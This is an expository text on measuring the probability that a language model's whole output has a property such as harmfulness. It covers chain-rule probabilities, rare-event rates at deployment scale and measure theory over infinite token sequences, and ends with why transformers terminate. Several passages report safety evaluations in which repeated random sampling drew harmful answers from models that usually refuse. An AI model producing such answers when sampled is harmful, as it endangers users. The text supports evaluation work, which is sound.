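# Defining and measuring the probability that a language model's whole output has a given property

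## What is being measured, and why next-token probabilities do not answer it directly

A language model is a computer program, now almost always a large neural network, that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece is. Software around the model picks one piece at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Safety questions usually concern the whole answer, such as whether it contains working instructions for making a poison, or whether an automated assistant's commands end up deleting a company's data. Because the pieces are picked at random, two runs on the same question can differ in whether the output has such a property. The quantity to measure is therefore the probability that the whole output has the property. The next-piece probabilities determine this quantity but do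 not give it directly.

### How a model produces an output

The pieces of text are called tokens, and a model's vocabulary is the finite set of all tokens it can read and write. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes tokens as sub-word units and says that a vocabulary usually has between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use because experiments on it need little compute, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. One of the tokens, called the end token and written EOS in formulas, marks the end of an output. The prompt is the text the model receives at the start, and the prefix is the text it has generated so far.

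The network takes the prompt and the prefix and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, giving positive numbers that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. The software draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the prefix and repeats the computation until it draws EOS. In practice, operators also set a maximum length. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on verifying language models, counts an output that reaches the maximum as complete even without EOS. Operators often also reshape the distribution before the draw, by setting a temperature or cutting off unlikely tokens, which changes the probabilities of whole outputs.

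The probability of one particular output follows from the chain rule of probability. If the prompt is $c$ and the output consists of the tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$, then

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Each factor is an entry in one next-token distribution. Aboulalaâ points out that the next-token distributions determine the probabilities of whole sequences, and vice versa.

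A toy model makes this concrete. Its vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and EOS, and an output stops at EOS or after three tokens, whichever comes first. For some fixed prompt, its next-token distributions include these:

| Prefix | a | b | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| a | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| a a | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| a b | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The output "a b EOS" has probability 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.018. The calculation for a real model is longer but no harder. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can compute all the factors for an existing text in a single run.

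### From one output to a property

Suppose now that b is a forbidden token and the question is whether an output contains b anywhere. In probability theory an event is a set of outcomes; here it is the set of all outputs that have the property. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its members:

$$P(E \mid c)=\sum_{x \in E} p(x \mid c).$$

The toy model has fifteen possible outputs, and eleven of them contain b. We can add their probabilities in three groups, according to where the first b appears. Once b appears, every continuation counts, and the probabilities of the continuations add up to one, so each group's total is the probability of the prefix ending in that first b. The outputs that begin with b have total probability 0.01, those that begin with "a b" have 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, and "a a b" has 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.108. The probability that the output contains b is therefore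 0.163.

That number is not in the table. Someone who looked only at the first row would see 0.01 for b and underestimate the risk by a factor of sixteen, because most of the ways to reach b pass through a, which looks harmless. Computing the exact probability of one bad output would not help either. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how often Anthropic's Claude models gave instructions for dangerous chemicals. For most of their experiments, they used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a telling keyword within it, because either can be computed in a single run of the model. They acknowledge, however, that the probability of one sentence may not reflect how likely the model is to say something useful to an attacker, who could use any of countless paraphrases just as well.

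What the table lacks is the continuation probability: the probability that an output with a given prefix will end up having the property. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, write it as a recursion. With $g$ for the continuation probability, $s$ for the prefix and $u$ running over the vocabulary,

$$g(s)=\sum_{u} p(u \mid c, s)\, g(su),$$

where $g$ is 1 for a complete output with the property and 0 for a complete output without it. In the toy model the prefix a has continuation probability 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.17, and the empty prefix has 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.17 = 0.163, the same answer as before. As Yang and colleagues observe, the value at the empty prefix is the very probability that one set out to find. The model hands over $p$ at every step. It does not hand over $g$, and to get $g$ one has to work backwards from all the possible endings.

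### The size of the sum

Working backwards is easy with fifteen outputs, but a real language model has far more. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257^10, or about 10^47, possible sequences of just ten tokens, which is shorter than an ordinary sentence. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 10^30 years. At a hundred tokens, there are about 10^470 sequences.

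Exact calculation becomes difficult well before an output reaches ten tokens. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) works out how many next-token distributions are needed to answer various questions about a sequence exactly. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, predicting the next token takes one distribution. Predicting the token $K$ places ahead takes a number that grows as $V^{K-1}$, because the answer depends on all the tokens that might come in between. For the probability that a given token first appears at place $K$, the number grows as $(V-1)^{K-1}$. With a vocabulary of a, b and c, the sequences in which a first appears at the third place are bba, bca, cba and cca. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 2.5 billion such sequences for a given token.

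Older and simpler models avoid this problem. In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one, so all histories that end in the same symbol have the same future. Merging them gives an exact answer in roughly $KV^2$ steps. A transformer's next-token distribution depends on the whole history, so two prefixes that differ in one early word may lead to quite different continuations. Boyd and colleagues note that such questions are NP-hard for neural sequence models in general, which means no known method answers all of them in time that grows only moderately with the length.

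A small share of the sequences usually carries most of the probability, so adding up the most likely ones can give a fair picture of what a model typically does. This is less helpful for safety. Wadhwa and colleagues stress that rare violations lie among the vast number of remaining sequences, each of which has almost no probability.

### Why very small probabilities matter

Developers deliberately make bad outputs rare. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) explains that a newly trained model often produces undesirable text fairly frequently, and that further training pushes this text into the tail of the distribution. Further training seldom eliminates it, and people use these models an enormous number of times.

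OpenAI (2025) stated in July of that year that people sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies this figure to a behaviour with a probability of one in a million. The expected number of occurrences is the number of outputs times the probability, here 2.5 × 10^9 × 10^-6, or 2,500 a day. The volume is probably higher now. Only weeks after the July statement, OpenAI (2025) gave a figure of 3 billion messages a day in a document on ChatGPT use in California, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports about twice as many users as the company claimed in July 2025.

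For some harms a single occurrence is bad enough, and then one wants the probability of at least one. If $N$ outputs are independent and each has the property with probability $p$, all of them lack it with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

$$P(\text{at least one})=1-(1-p)^N.$$

This probability is nearly equal to $Np$ when $Np$ is well below one. For larger $Np$ the two differ, and they are easy to confuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a 10^-6 probability of a harmful output, and equates the formula with $Np = 1$. One is the expected number of harmful outputs per day, but the probability of at least one is about 0.63. By the same formula, a test of a thousand outputs has only about a 0.1% chance of containing a one-in-a-million event. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets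 at hundreds to thousands of queries.

The figure of 2,500 a day holds only if one in a million is the average over all the messages people send. If it is the probability of a bad answer to one particular prompt, and ten people a day send that prompt, the expected wait for a bad answer is 100,000 days. Jones and colleagues therefore give each query its own probability $p_i$ and write the chance of at least one bad answer as $1-\prod_i (1-p_i)$, which reduces to the simpler formula when all the $p_i$ are equal. In their experience, a few queries with unusually high probabilities often account for much of the total risk.

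Small probabilities of this kind do turn up in measurements. Angell and colleagues gave five openly available models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any trick to get round the safety training. When they always took the most probable next token, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random outputs per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automatic classifier was used to label answers as harmful, and its mistakes matter with so many draws. By the formula above, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. The higher percentages may well be inflated. But it would still take a remarkably accurate classifier to conclude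 safely that a model which refuses once will always refuse.

### From the question to a number

"The probability that the output is harmful" is well defined only after several steps. First, we define the probability space by specifying which sequences count as possible outcomes, including infinite ones that never reach an end token, and how the next-token distributions assign probability to sets of them. Next, we check whether generation always ends. If it has a positive probability of never ending, the finite outputs have a total probability below one, and Aboulalaâ describes such a model as leaking probability to infinite sequences. Then we state the property "harmful" as an event, meaning a set of sequences, because the sum above is taken over a set.

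The next things to fix are the distribution and the judge. Changing a network's temperature setting changes the distribution, so for this purpose it produces a different model. The judge is the rule, classifier or person that decides whether a given output has the property. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal definition, so every result is relative to the chosen judge. They require their judge to be deterministic and to depend only on the response. Once all of this is fixed, and only then, the probability has one definite value that can be estimated or bounded.

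An estimate is a single number, calculated from random samples, that is a best guess at the probability. A confidence interval is a range calculated from random samples by a method whose ranges contain the true probability in a stated share of repetitions, commonly 95%. A certain bound is a limit that the true probability provably cannot cross, whichever samples are drawn.

If someone draws 1,000 outputs for a prompt and none has the property, the estimated probability is zero. The 95% confidence interval extends up to 0.3% or 0.4%, depending on the formula, so it does not rule out a probability of one in a million. Adding up the probabilities of outputs, instead of sampling them, gives guaranteed bounds. In the toy model, the first two rows of the table show that outputs beginning with b or "a b", which all contain the forbidden token, have a total probability of 0.055. Outputs beginning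 with "a a" have a total probability of 0.54 and may or may not go on to contain b. All other outputs have ended without it. The probability of the event therefore lies between 0.055 and 0.595. This range is wide, but it must contain the true value, which is 0.163, and each further row can only narrow it.

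## Building a probability space over infinite token sequences

The toy model above stopped after at most three tokens and had fifteen possible outputs. We could find the probability of any property by adding up the probabilities of the outputs that had it. Without the length limit, some outputs may never end, and this method can fail for sets of endless outputs.

### The coin-toss paradox

Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, illustrate the difficulty with a model that tosses a fair coin forever. It writes H or T with probability 1/2 each at every step, and EOS has probability 0. Take any one infinite sequence, such as HTHTHT and so on. Its first $n$ tokens come up with probability $2^{-n}$, so the whole sequence has a probability of at most $2^{-n}$ for every $n$, which leaves only 0. The same holds for every other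 sequence. Yet the model is certain to produce some infinite sequence, so together they have probability 1. Splitting the set of all sequences into its members seems to give

$$1=P(\{H,T\}^\infty)=\sum_{\omega}P(\{\omega\})=\sum_{\omega}0=0.$$

The mistake is in the second equals sign. Probabilities of disjoint sets add up if there are finitely many sets or countably many, meaning that we can number them first, second, third and so on. We can't number the infinite sequences of H and T this way. Given any numbered list of them, we can write down a sequence that differs from the first one in its first token, from the second one in its second token, and so on, so it is not on the list. The rules of probability therefore don't allow the sum over all $\omega$, and there is no contradiction.

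Length behaves in the same way. Each point in the unit interval has length 0 but the whole interval has length 1, so adding up the lengths of the points doesn't give the length of the interval. An exercise in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) is to show that fair coin tossing and length on the unit interval are the same probability space. With H as 0 and T as 1, each sequence is the binary expansion of a number between 0 and 1. The sequences that begin with HHT become the numbers from 1/8 to 1/4, an interval whose length, 1/8, is the probability of tossing HHT.

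Finite outputs don't have this problem because we can number them, starting with the shortest. For infinite sequences, we must assign probabilities to sets of sequences from the start.

### Events and probability measures

Du and colleagues start with an outcome space $\Omega$, the set of everything that can happen, which they define as all infinite sequences of tokens. They treat EOS as a token like any other, so a finite output is represented by a sequence that contains an EOS followed by arbitrary tokens. A later step removes those arbitrary tokens.

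A σ-algebra over $\Omega$ is a collection $\mathcal F$ of subsets of $\Omega$ that meets three conditions:

1. $\Omega$ itself belongs to $\mathcal F$.
2. If a set belongs to $\mathcal F$, so does its complement.
3. If each of finitely or countably many sets belongs to $\mathcal F$, so does their union.

The members of $\mathcal F$ are called events, or measurable sets. If "b appears at position $n$" is an event for every $n$, then "b appears somewhere" is an event by the third condition, and "b appears nowhere" is an event by the second.

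A probability measure $P$ gives each set in $\mathcal F$ a number from 0 to 1, with $P(\Omega)=1$ and

$$P\Big(\bigcup_n E_n\Big)=\sum_n P(E_n)$$

for any finite or countable family of disjoint events. This last property is countable additivity. It remains to find a suitable $\mathcal F$, and to show that some $P$ on it agrees with the model's next-token distributions.

### Cylinder sets and their probabilities

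The example throughout is a small model with two ordinary tokens, a and b, plus EOS. At every step, it draws a with probability 0.5, b with probability 0.1 and EOS with probability 0.4, regardless of the earlier tokens.

For a set $H$ of token strings of length $k$, the cylinder set $\bar C(H)$ is the set of all infinite sequences whose first $k$ tokens form a string in $H$. The number $k$ is its rank. If $H=\{ab\}$, the cylinder set contains all sequences that begin with "a b". If $H=\{ab,\ bb,\ \text{EOS}\,b\}$, it contains all sequences whose second token is "b". The set of sequences that contain "b" anywhere is not a cylinder set because, for every $k$, a sequence that starts with $k$ copies of "a" may or may not contain "b" later.

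The cylinders form an algebra, a collection that meets the first two conditions for a σ-algebra but the third only for finite unions. The whole space is the cylinder of all strings of length $k$. The complement of a cylinder is the cylinder of the remaining strings of the same length. In the example, three of the nine strings of length two have b in second place, so the complement is the cylinder of the other six. To unite two cylinders of different rank, we rewrite the lower-rank one at the higher rank and then merge the two lists of strings. For instance, "begins with a" is the same set as "begins with aa, ab or a EOS", so it also has rank two.

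The chain rule supplies the values. Du and colleagues set

$$P_0(\bar C(H))=\sum_{x\in H}\bar p(x),$$

where $\bar p(x)$ is the product of the next-token probabilities along $x$. In the small model, "begins with a b" gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. "Has b in second place" gets 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.10, as it should, since b has probability 0.1 at every step.

Several lists can describe the same cylinder, so we have to check that they all give it the same value. Suppose $H_1$ has strings of length $k_1$, $H_2$ has longer strings of length $k_2$, and both describe the same cylinder. Then $H_2$ consists of every string in $H_1$ followed by every possible string of $k_2-k_1$ further tokens. Given any string in $H_1$, the probabilities of its continuations add up to one, so the two totals agree. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, reach the same conclusion by induction,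 lengthening the strings one token at a time. In the small model, "begins with a" has the value 0.5 at rank one and 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.5 at rank two.

Finite additivity follows because we can write any two disjoint cylinders at the same rank. Their lists then have no string in common, so the sum over the combined list equals the two lists' sums added together.

### Why countable additivity holds

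Suppose a cylinder $A$ is the union of infinitely many disjoint cylinders $A_1, A_2,\dots$ To extend $P_0$ to a proper measure, we need $P_0(A)$ to equal the infinite sum of the $P_0(A_n)$. Let $B_n$ be what remains of $A$ after we take away the first $n$ pieces. It is a cylinder as well, and by finite additivity

$$P_0(A)=P_0(A_1)+\dots+P_0(A_n)+P_0(B_n).$$

The sets $B_n$ are decreasing and no sequence belongs to all of them, so it is enough to show that whenever cylinders $C_1\supseteq C_2\supseteq\dots$ have an empty intersection, their values go to 0.

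If shrinking cylinders $C_1 \supseteq C_2 \supseteq \dots$ have no sequence in common, their values tend to 0, because the vocabulary is finite. To see why, suppose that no $C_n$ is empty, and pick one sequence from each. Since there are only finitely many tokens, infinitely many of the chosen sequences share a first token, infinitely many of those share a second token, and so on. Let $\omega$ be the sequence of these shared tokens. For any cylinder $C_m$ of rank $k$, infinitely many chosen sequences agree with $\omega$ on the first $k$ tokens, and all but finitely many of these lie in $C_m$. Membership in $C_m$ depends only on the first $k$ tokens, so $\omega$ is in $C_m$ as well. This holds for every $m$, so the cylinders have $\omega$ in common. Therefore, if they have no sequence in common, some $C_n$ must be empty, and the value is exactly 0 from there on. This also means that a cylinder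 can never be split into infinitely many disjoint non-empty cylinders.

Du and colleagues derive this from two theorems in topology, Tychonoff's on products of compact spaces and Cantor's on nested compact sets. Their written proof, which is by contradiction, mistakenly starts from the assumption that the intersection of the $C_n$ has a positive value. The correct starting assumption is that the values $P_0(C_n)$ stay above some positive number. *When is a Language Process a Language Model?* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses this correct assumption.

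*Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) covers this step in one line, arguing that a finite vocabulary gives only countably many cylinders and that additivity is automatic once we rewrite them all at a common length. The conclusion is right, but the argument is incomplete because infinitely many cylinders may have no common length. A countable algebra doesn't guarantee countable additivity either. For example, the sets of whole numbers that are finite or have a finite complement form a countable algebra. If we give the finite sets the value 0 and the others the value 1, finite additivity holds but countable additivity fails, because the set of all whole numbers has value 1 while each single-number set has value 0.

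### From cylinders to all events

Let $\sigma(\bar{\mathcal C})$ be the smallest σ-algebra that contains all the cylinders. By Carathéodory's extension theorem, exactly one probability measure on $\sigma(\bar{\mathcal C})$ agrees with $P_0$ on every cylinder.

The proof measures an arbitrary set $E$ from outside. We cover $E$ with countably many cylinders, add up their values, and look for the cheapest cover:

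$$P^*(E)=\inf\Big\{\sum_i P_0(C_i)\ :\ E\subseteq \bigcup_i C_i\Big\}.$$

*Method I revisited* (2026), a paper on measure theory, calls this the Method I outer measure. Every subset of $\Omega$ has an outer measure, but the outer measure of a union of disjoint sets is not always the sum of their outer measures. We therefore keep only the sets $E$ for which $P^*(A)=P^*(A\cap E)+P^*(A\setminus E)$ for every $A\subseteq\Omega$. These sets form a σ-algebra that includes the cylinders, and $P^*$ is countably additive on it.

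The measure must also be unique. If two measures could agree with the same next-token distributions and still differ on whole outputs, "the probability that the output is harmful" would have no definite value. Madden and colleagues prove that next-token distributions and probability measures on infinite sequences correspond one to one, if we ignore the distributions after prefixes that can never occur. They use the fact that two measures must be equal if they agree on every cylinder of the simplest kind, "begins with $x$" for a single string $x$. They point out that earlier work had shown only that the step from the whole cylinder algebra to the σ-algebra is unique. This gap was small because, as they also remark, every cylinder is a finite union of disjoint single-string cylinders, so additivity already fixes its value. In practice, the result means that two systems with the same next-token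 distributions after every prefix they can reach give every event the same probability, however differently they work inside.

### Cutting at the first end token

So far the measure covers raw infinite sequences, including whatever comes after an EOS. Du and colleagues define a function $X$ that turns a raw sequence into an output. If the sequence contains an EOS, $X$ keeps the tokens before the first one. If it contains none, $X$ leaves the sequence as it is. The possible outputs are then all finite strings and all infinite sequences of ordinary tokens. A set $E$ of outputs receives the probability of the raw sequences that lead to it:

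$$P(X\in E)=P(\{\omega : X(\omega)\in E\}).$$

This makes sense only if the set on the right is an event. Consider the outputs that begin with a string $x$ of ordinary tokens. A raw sequence produces one of them if it begins with $x$ and then either reaches its first EOS after some finite string or never reaches an EOS. The sequences that reach an EOS form a countable union of cylinders, and those that never do form a countable intersection of cylinders. Both sets are therefore events, and Du and colleagues show that this is enough to cover every event built from output prefixes.

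A single finite output $x$ comes from exactly one cylinder, that of the string "$x$ EOS". Its probability is $\bar p(x)\,\bar p(\text{EOS}\mid x)$, the same product of next-token probabilities as before. Since $x$ contains no EOS, the raw sequence begins with $x$ exactly when the output does, so $\bar p(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$. Writing $C(x)$ for the set of outputs that begin with $x$, and assuming that this set has positive probability, we can rearrange:

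$$\bar p(\text{EOS}\mid x)=\frac{P(X=x)}{P(X\in C(x))}=P(X=x\mid X\in C(x)).$$

The end-token probability after $x$ is thus the conditional probability that an output stops after $x$, given that it begins with $x$. In the small model, the output "a b" has probability 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, and the outputs that begin with "a b" have total probability 0.05, so the conditional probability is 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4. Du and colleagues use this to explain the end token, since its probabilities can be calculated from a distribution over outputs without assuming the token in advance.

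### Two other routes to the same measure

In their 2024 paper, Du and colleagues replace the direct construction with Kolmogorov's extension theorem, which *Method I revisited* describes as the basic existence theorem for measures of this kind. The theorem starts from a family of joint distributions, one for each finite choice of token positions. The family must be consistent, meaning that listing the positions in another order doesn't change any probability, and summing over all tokens at one position gives the distribution for the remaining positions. If it is, exactly one measure on infinite sequences has these joint distributions. Chain-rule products give the distributions for positions 1 to $t$, and summing over skipped positions gives the rest, so the family is consistent by construction.

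The paper presents this as simpler and more direct, which is fair if one cites the theorem rather than proving it. But the mathematical content of the two routes is much the same. The proof in the paper's appendix defines values on an algebra, checks that they do not depend on how each set is described, uses compactness to get countable additivity, and ends with Carathéodory's theorem. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* also finish their proof of Kolmogorov's result with Carathéodory's theorem.

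The Kolmogorov route adds a random variable $X_t$ for the token at each position $t$. The position of the first end token, $\tau=\inf\{t: X_t=\text{EOS}\}$, is then a stopping time, meaning that the first $t$ tokens always determine whether it has arrived by step $t$. Theorems about stopping times and martingales therefore apply, and the 2024 paper uses them to study when generation ends. The direct construction shows more clearly where each probability comes from.

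Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning*, also rely on Kolmogorov's theorem but first change the model. They make the end token, EOS, absorbing, so that after it appears, every later token is EOS with probability 1. Sequences in which an ordinary token follows an EOS remain in the space, but for each position $k$, the set of sequences with an EOS at $k$ and an ordinary token right after it has probability 0, because every product of token probabilities for that set contains a factor of 0. There are countably many positions, so all these sequences together have probability 0 and can be ignored. Each remaining sequence matches exactly one output. A finite output $w$ corresponds to $w$ followed by EOS forever, and its probability is the product of the token probabilities through the first EOS, since every later factor is 1.

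This version needs no cutting function, because every output is already a single point of the space. Carrasco and colleagues needed this version for models under a restriction, such as a rule that allows only the $k$ most likely tokens at each step. Such rules can reduce the probability of EOS to zero after some prefixes, but the proof still works. However, this version requires replacing whatever the network would compute after an end token, which Du and colleagues can leave unchanged. Both versions give outputs the same probabilities, because the two measures agree on every output prefix.

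The outcome space needs to include sequences that never end. A technical note by Aboulalaâ uses an absorbing end symbol and the same stopping time, but lists only finite sequences as outcomes. Its space therefore has no outcome for a model that generates forever, a case the note later discusses.

### Sets that have no probability

A set is non-measurable if it lies outside the σ-algebra, so that $P$ assigns it no value. Such sets exist even for the fair coin. Group the infinite sequences of H and T so that two sequences are in the same group if they differ in only finitely many places, and let $S$ contain exactly one sequence from each group. Flipping the tokens at a fixed finite set of places in every sequence in $S$ gives a copy of $S$. There are countably many such copies, no two overlap, and together they contain every sequence. Because the coin is fair, flipping does not change the probability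 of any event, so if $S$ had a probability, all the copies would have the same one. The total would then be 0 if that probability were 0 and infinite if it were positive, but it has to be 1, so $S$ has no probability.

Picking one sequence from each group requires the Axiom of Choice, the principle that one can choose a member from every set in a collection even without a rule for choosing. The argument is a coin-toss version of Vitali's 1905 argument about length, which depends on a set's length staying the same when the set is shifted. Du and colleagues mention Vitali's sets but don't rely on them, because shifting has no natural meaning for token sequences. They instead use a theorem published by Stanisław Ulam in 1930, which does not depend on any symmetry.

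Ulam's theorem concerns sets of size $\aleph_1$, the smallest uncountable size. Under the Axiom of Choice, if a finite measure is defined on every subset of such a set and gives each point measure 0, then the whole set has measure 0. The set of infinite sequences of H and T has size $2^{\aleph_0}$, which equals $\aleph_1$ if the Continuum Hypothesis holds. Under both assumptions, therefore, no probability measure can cover all subsets of the coin-toss space and give each sequence probability 0. This result is conditional, because the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the Continuum Hypothesis. It is also broader than the argument with $S$, which rules out only the measure that treats heads and tails alike.

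In an appendix, Du and colleagues estimate how many sets the σ-algebra leaves out. They start from the countably many cylinders and add all countable unions and complements. They repeat this step through all the countable ordinals, which continue beyond the first infinitely many rounds. The result is the full σ-algebra, which has at most $2^{\aleph_0}$ members. The space has $2^{2^{\aleph_0}}$ subsets, a strictly larger infinity. They conclude that most subsets are non-measurable, although mathematicians have rarely constructed explicit examples. The count does not depend on the Continuum Hypothesis.

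The fact that most sets lie outside the smallest σ-algebra is less serious than it sounds, because one could safely give many of them probability 0. For example, the coin-toss sequences with H in every odd place form an event of probability 0 that has $2^{\aleph_0}$ members. This event also has $2^{2^{\aleph_0}}$ subsets, all with outer measure 0. A set like $S$ is a more serious case, but nobody can say which sequences it contains. Every set of finite outputs is measurable, because it is a countable union of single outputs, so a safety property could be non-measurable only because of its endless outputs.

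### An event that no fixed number of tokens settles

In the small model, let the event $E$ be that the output contains b, with no limit on length. The output contains b exactly when the raw sequence has some number of a's, possibly none, and then a b before any EOS. So $E$ is the union of the cylinders "b", "a b", "a a b" and so on. They are disjoint, and countable additivity gives

$$P(E)=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}0.5^n\times 0.1=\frac{0.1}{1-0.5}=0.2.$$

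Cutting off the sum gives guaranteed bounds. After ten tokens, the cylinders found so far have a total probability of about 0.1998. The only undecided case is a run of ten a's, which has probability 0.5^10, or about 0.001, so the true value lies between 0.1998 and 0.2008.

We can check this result against the complement, the outputs without b. Each is either a finite run of a's or the endless run. The finite runs have total probability 0.4 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The endless run belongs to every cylinder "begins with $n$ a's", so its probability is at most $0.5^n$ for every $n$ and must be 0. Adding the 0.2 for outputs that contain b gives 0.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.

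The recursion for the continuation probability also gives the right answer. This probability stays the same as long as only a's have appeared, so $g=0.1+0.5g$ and $g=0.2$. Without a length limit, however, the recursion does not always determine the probability. For a model that writes a at every step with certainty, it reduces to $g=g$, which any number satisfies. The measure still gives $E$ probability 0, because every cylinder in the union has probability 0.

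The small model's chance of drawing no EOS in the first $n$ steps is $0.6^n$, which tends to 0 as $n$ grows, so the model produces an endless output with probability 0. With other next-token distributions, the limit can be positive, and it is then the probability of an endless output.

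## Checking that generation ends

A model is tight if its generation ends with probability one, or equivalently if the probabilities of its finite outputs add up to one. Checking whether the end-token probability is ever zero is not a valid test for tightness, and Du and colleagues give small examples that show why.

### Three small models

The first example is a bigram model, whose next-token distribution depends only on the last token. It always starts with a. After a, it draws a with probability 0.7, b with 0.2 and EOS with 0.1. After b, it draws b with certainty. Only outputs made up entirely of a's can end, so the finite outputs have total probability

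$$0.1+0.7\times 0.1+0.7^2\times 0.1+\dots=\frac{0.1}{1-0.7}=\frac13.$$

The other 2/3 is the probability that the run reaches b, after which it writes b forever. If we change the last rule so that b is followed by b with probability 0.9 and by EOS with 0.1, the model becomes tight. Du and colleagues prove that a model with finitely many states, such as this one, is tight exactly when EOS is reachable from every state that a run can enter.

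The second example is a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one token to the next. Its vocabulary contains only `a` and EOS. The state is a number that starts at 0 and grows by 1 with each token. This number is the score of `a`, while the score of EOS stays at 0. After $t$ tokens, the softmax function gives EOS the probability $1/(e^t+1)$, which is 0.5, 0.27, 0.12, 0.05 and so on. These probabilities are always positive, but they fall so fast that the finite outputs have a total probability of only about 0.702, and roughly 30% of runs never end.

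In the third example, another recurrent network, the state grows much more slowly and the end-token probability at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)$. This also tends to 0, but the probability of getting through the first $n$ steps without an end token is

$$\frac12\times\frac23\times\dots\times\frac{n}{n+1}=\frac{1}{n+1},$$

which tends to 0 as well, so the model is tight. Its mean length is nevertheless infinite. The mean number of steps equals the sum of the survival probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, and this sum has no limit.

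A model can be tight even if its end-token probability is 0 at some steps. For example, a model with end-token probability 0.1 at every even step and 0 at every odd step is tight.

### The exact criterion

Let $s_t$ be the probability that the end token comes at step $t$, given that it has not come earlier. It is the average of the end-token probabilities after all strings $x$ of $t-1$ ordinary tokens, weighted by the probability of each string:

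$$s_t=\frac{\sum_x \bar p(x)\,\bar p(\text{EOS}\mid x)}{\sum_x \bar p(x)}.$$

A model is tight if and only if $s_t=1$ for some $t$ or $\sum_t s_t=\infty$. Du and colleagues credit this criterion to a 2022 paper by Clara Meister and colleagues. They prove it with the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two standard results about infinite sequences of events, but a more elementary proof also works.

To survive $T$ steps, a run has to survive each of them in turn, so

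$$P(\tau>T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-s_t),$$

where $\tau$ is the position of the first end token, as before. The probability of an endless output is the limit of this product as $T$ grows. If some $s_t$ equals 1, the product is 0 from that step on. Suppose, then, that every $s_t$ is below 1.

If the $s_t$ add up to infinity, the model is tight, because $1-s\le e^{-s}$ implies that the product is at most $e^{-(s_1+\dots+s_T)}$, which tends to 0.

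If the sum is finite, there is a step $m$ from which the remaining $s_t$ add up to at most 1/2. A run that reaches step $m$ then ends with probability at most 1/2, so it goes on forever with probability at least 1/2. The probability of reaching step $m$ is positive, because it is a product of finitely many positive factors, so the model is not tight.

In the second example, the end-token probabilities add up to about 0.96, so by the criterion some runs never end. In the third, the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite. In the bigram model, almost all runs that last a long time have moved into b, so $s_t$ shrinks by about 30% at each step and the sum is finite.

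For a real model we can't compute $s_t$, because the number of strings in the average grows exponentially with $t$. Du and colleagues therefore use a sufficient condition. A model is tight if the end-token probability after every string of $t-1$ tokens is at least $f(t)$, and the sum of $f(t)$ over all $t$ is infinite.

Their 2024 paper derives both results from martingale theory, the branch of probability that deals with processes that reveal information step by step. The Lévy–Borel–Cantelli theorem applies to a sequence of events in which the outcome of the $t$-th event is known by step $t$. With probability one, infinitely many of the events happen exactly when their conditional probabilities, given the past, add up to infinity. Du and colleagues apply the theorem to the events "EOS has appeared by step $t$". Once one of these happens, all later ones do too, so infinitely many happen exactly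 when the run ends.

We can choose what counts as the past. The theorem gives the criterion above if the past is only whether the run has ended, and a test for single runs if it is the whole text so far. In the bigram model, for instance, once a run has passed into b, the end token has probability 0 at every later step, so the sum of the run's end-token probabilities stays finite and the run never ends. The paper acknowledges that its applications of the theorem give only criteria that were already known.

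### Why a transformer ends

Du and colleagues prove that every transformer of fixed depth is tight. The proof finds a positive number $\varepsilon$ that the end-token probability never falls below, however long the text becomes:

1. Each input vector is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. There are finitely many token vectors, and the entries of the position vectors lie between −1 and 1. All possible inputs therefore lie in one closed and bounded region.
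2. An attention block replaces each vector with a weighted average of vectors in the text, using positive weights that add up to 1. An average is never longer than the longest vector that goes into it, so the results stay within a fixed distance of the origin even if the text has a million tokens.
3. The other parts of a layer act on one vector at a time and are continuous. Continuous functions turn compact sets, which here means closed and bounded ones, into compact sets.
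4. The number of layers is fixed. Going through them one by one, we find that all final vectors lie in a single compact set that doesn't depend on the length of the text.
5. The end-token probability is a continuous function of the final vector, and the softmax function never gives exactly 0. A continuous function on a compact set attains its minimum, so the smallest possible end-token probability is some $\varepsilon>0$.

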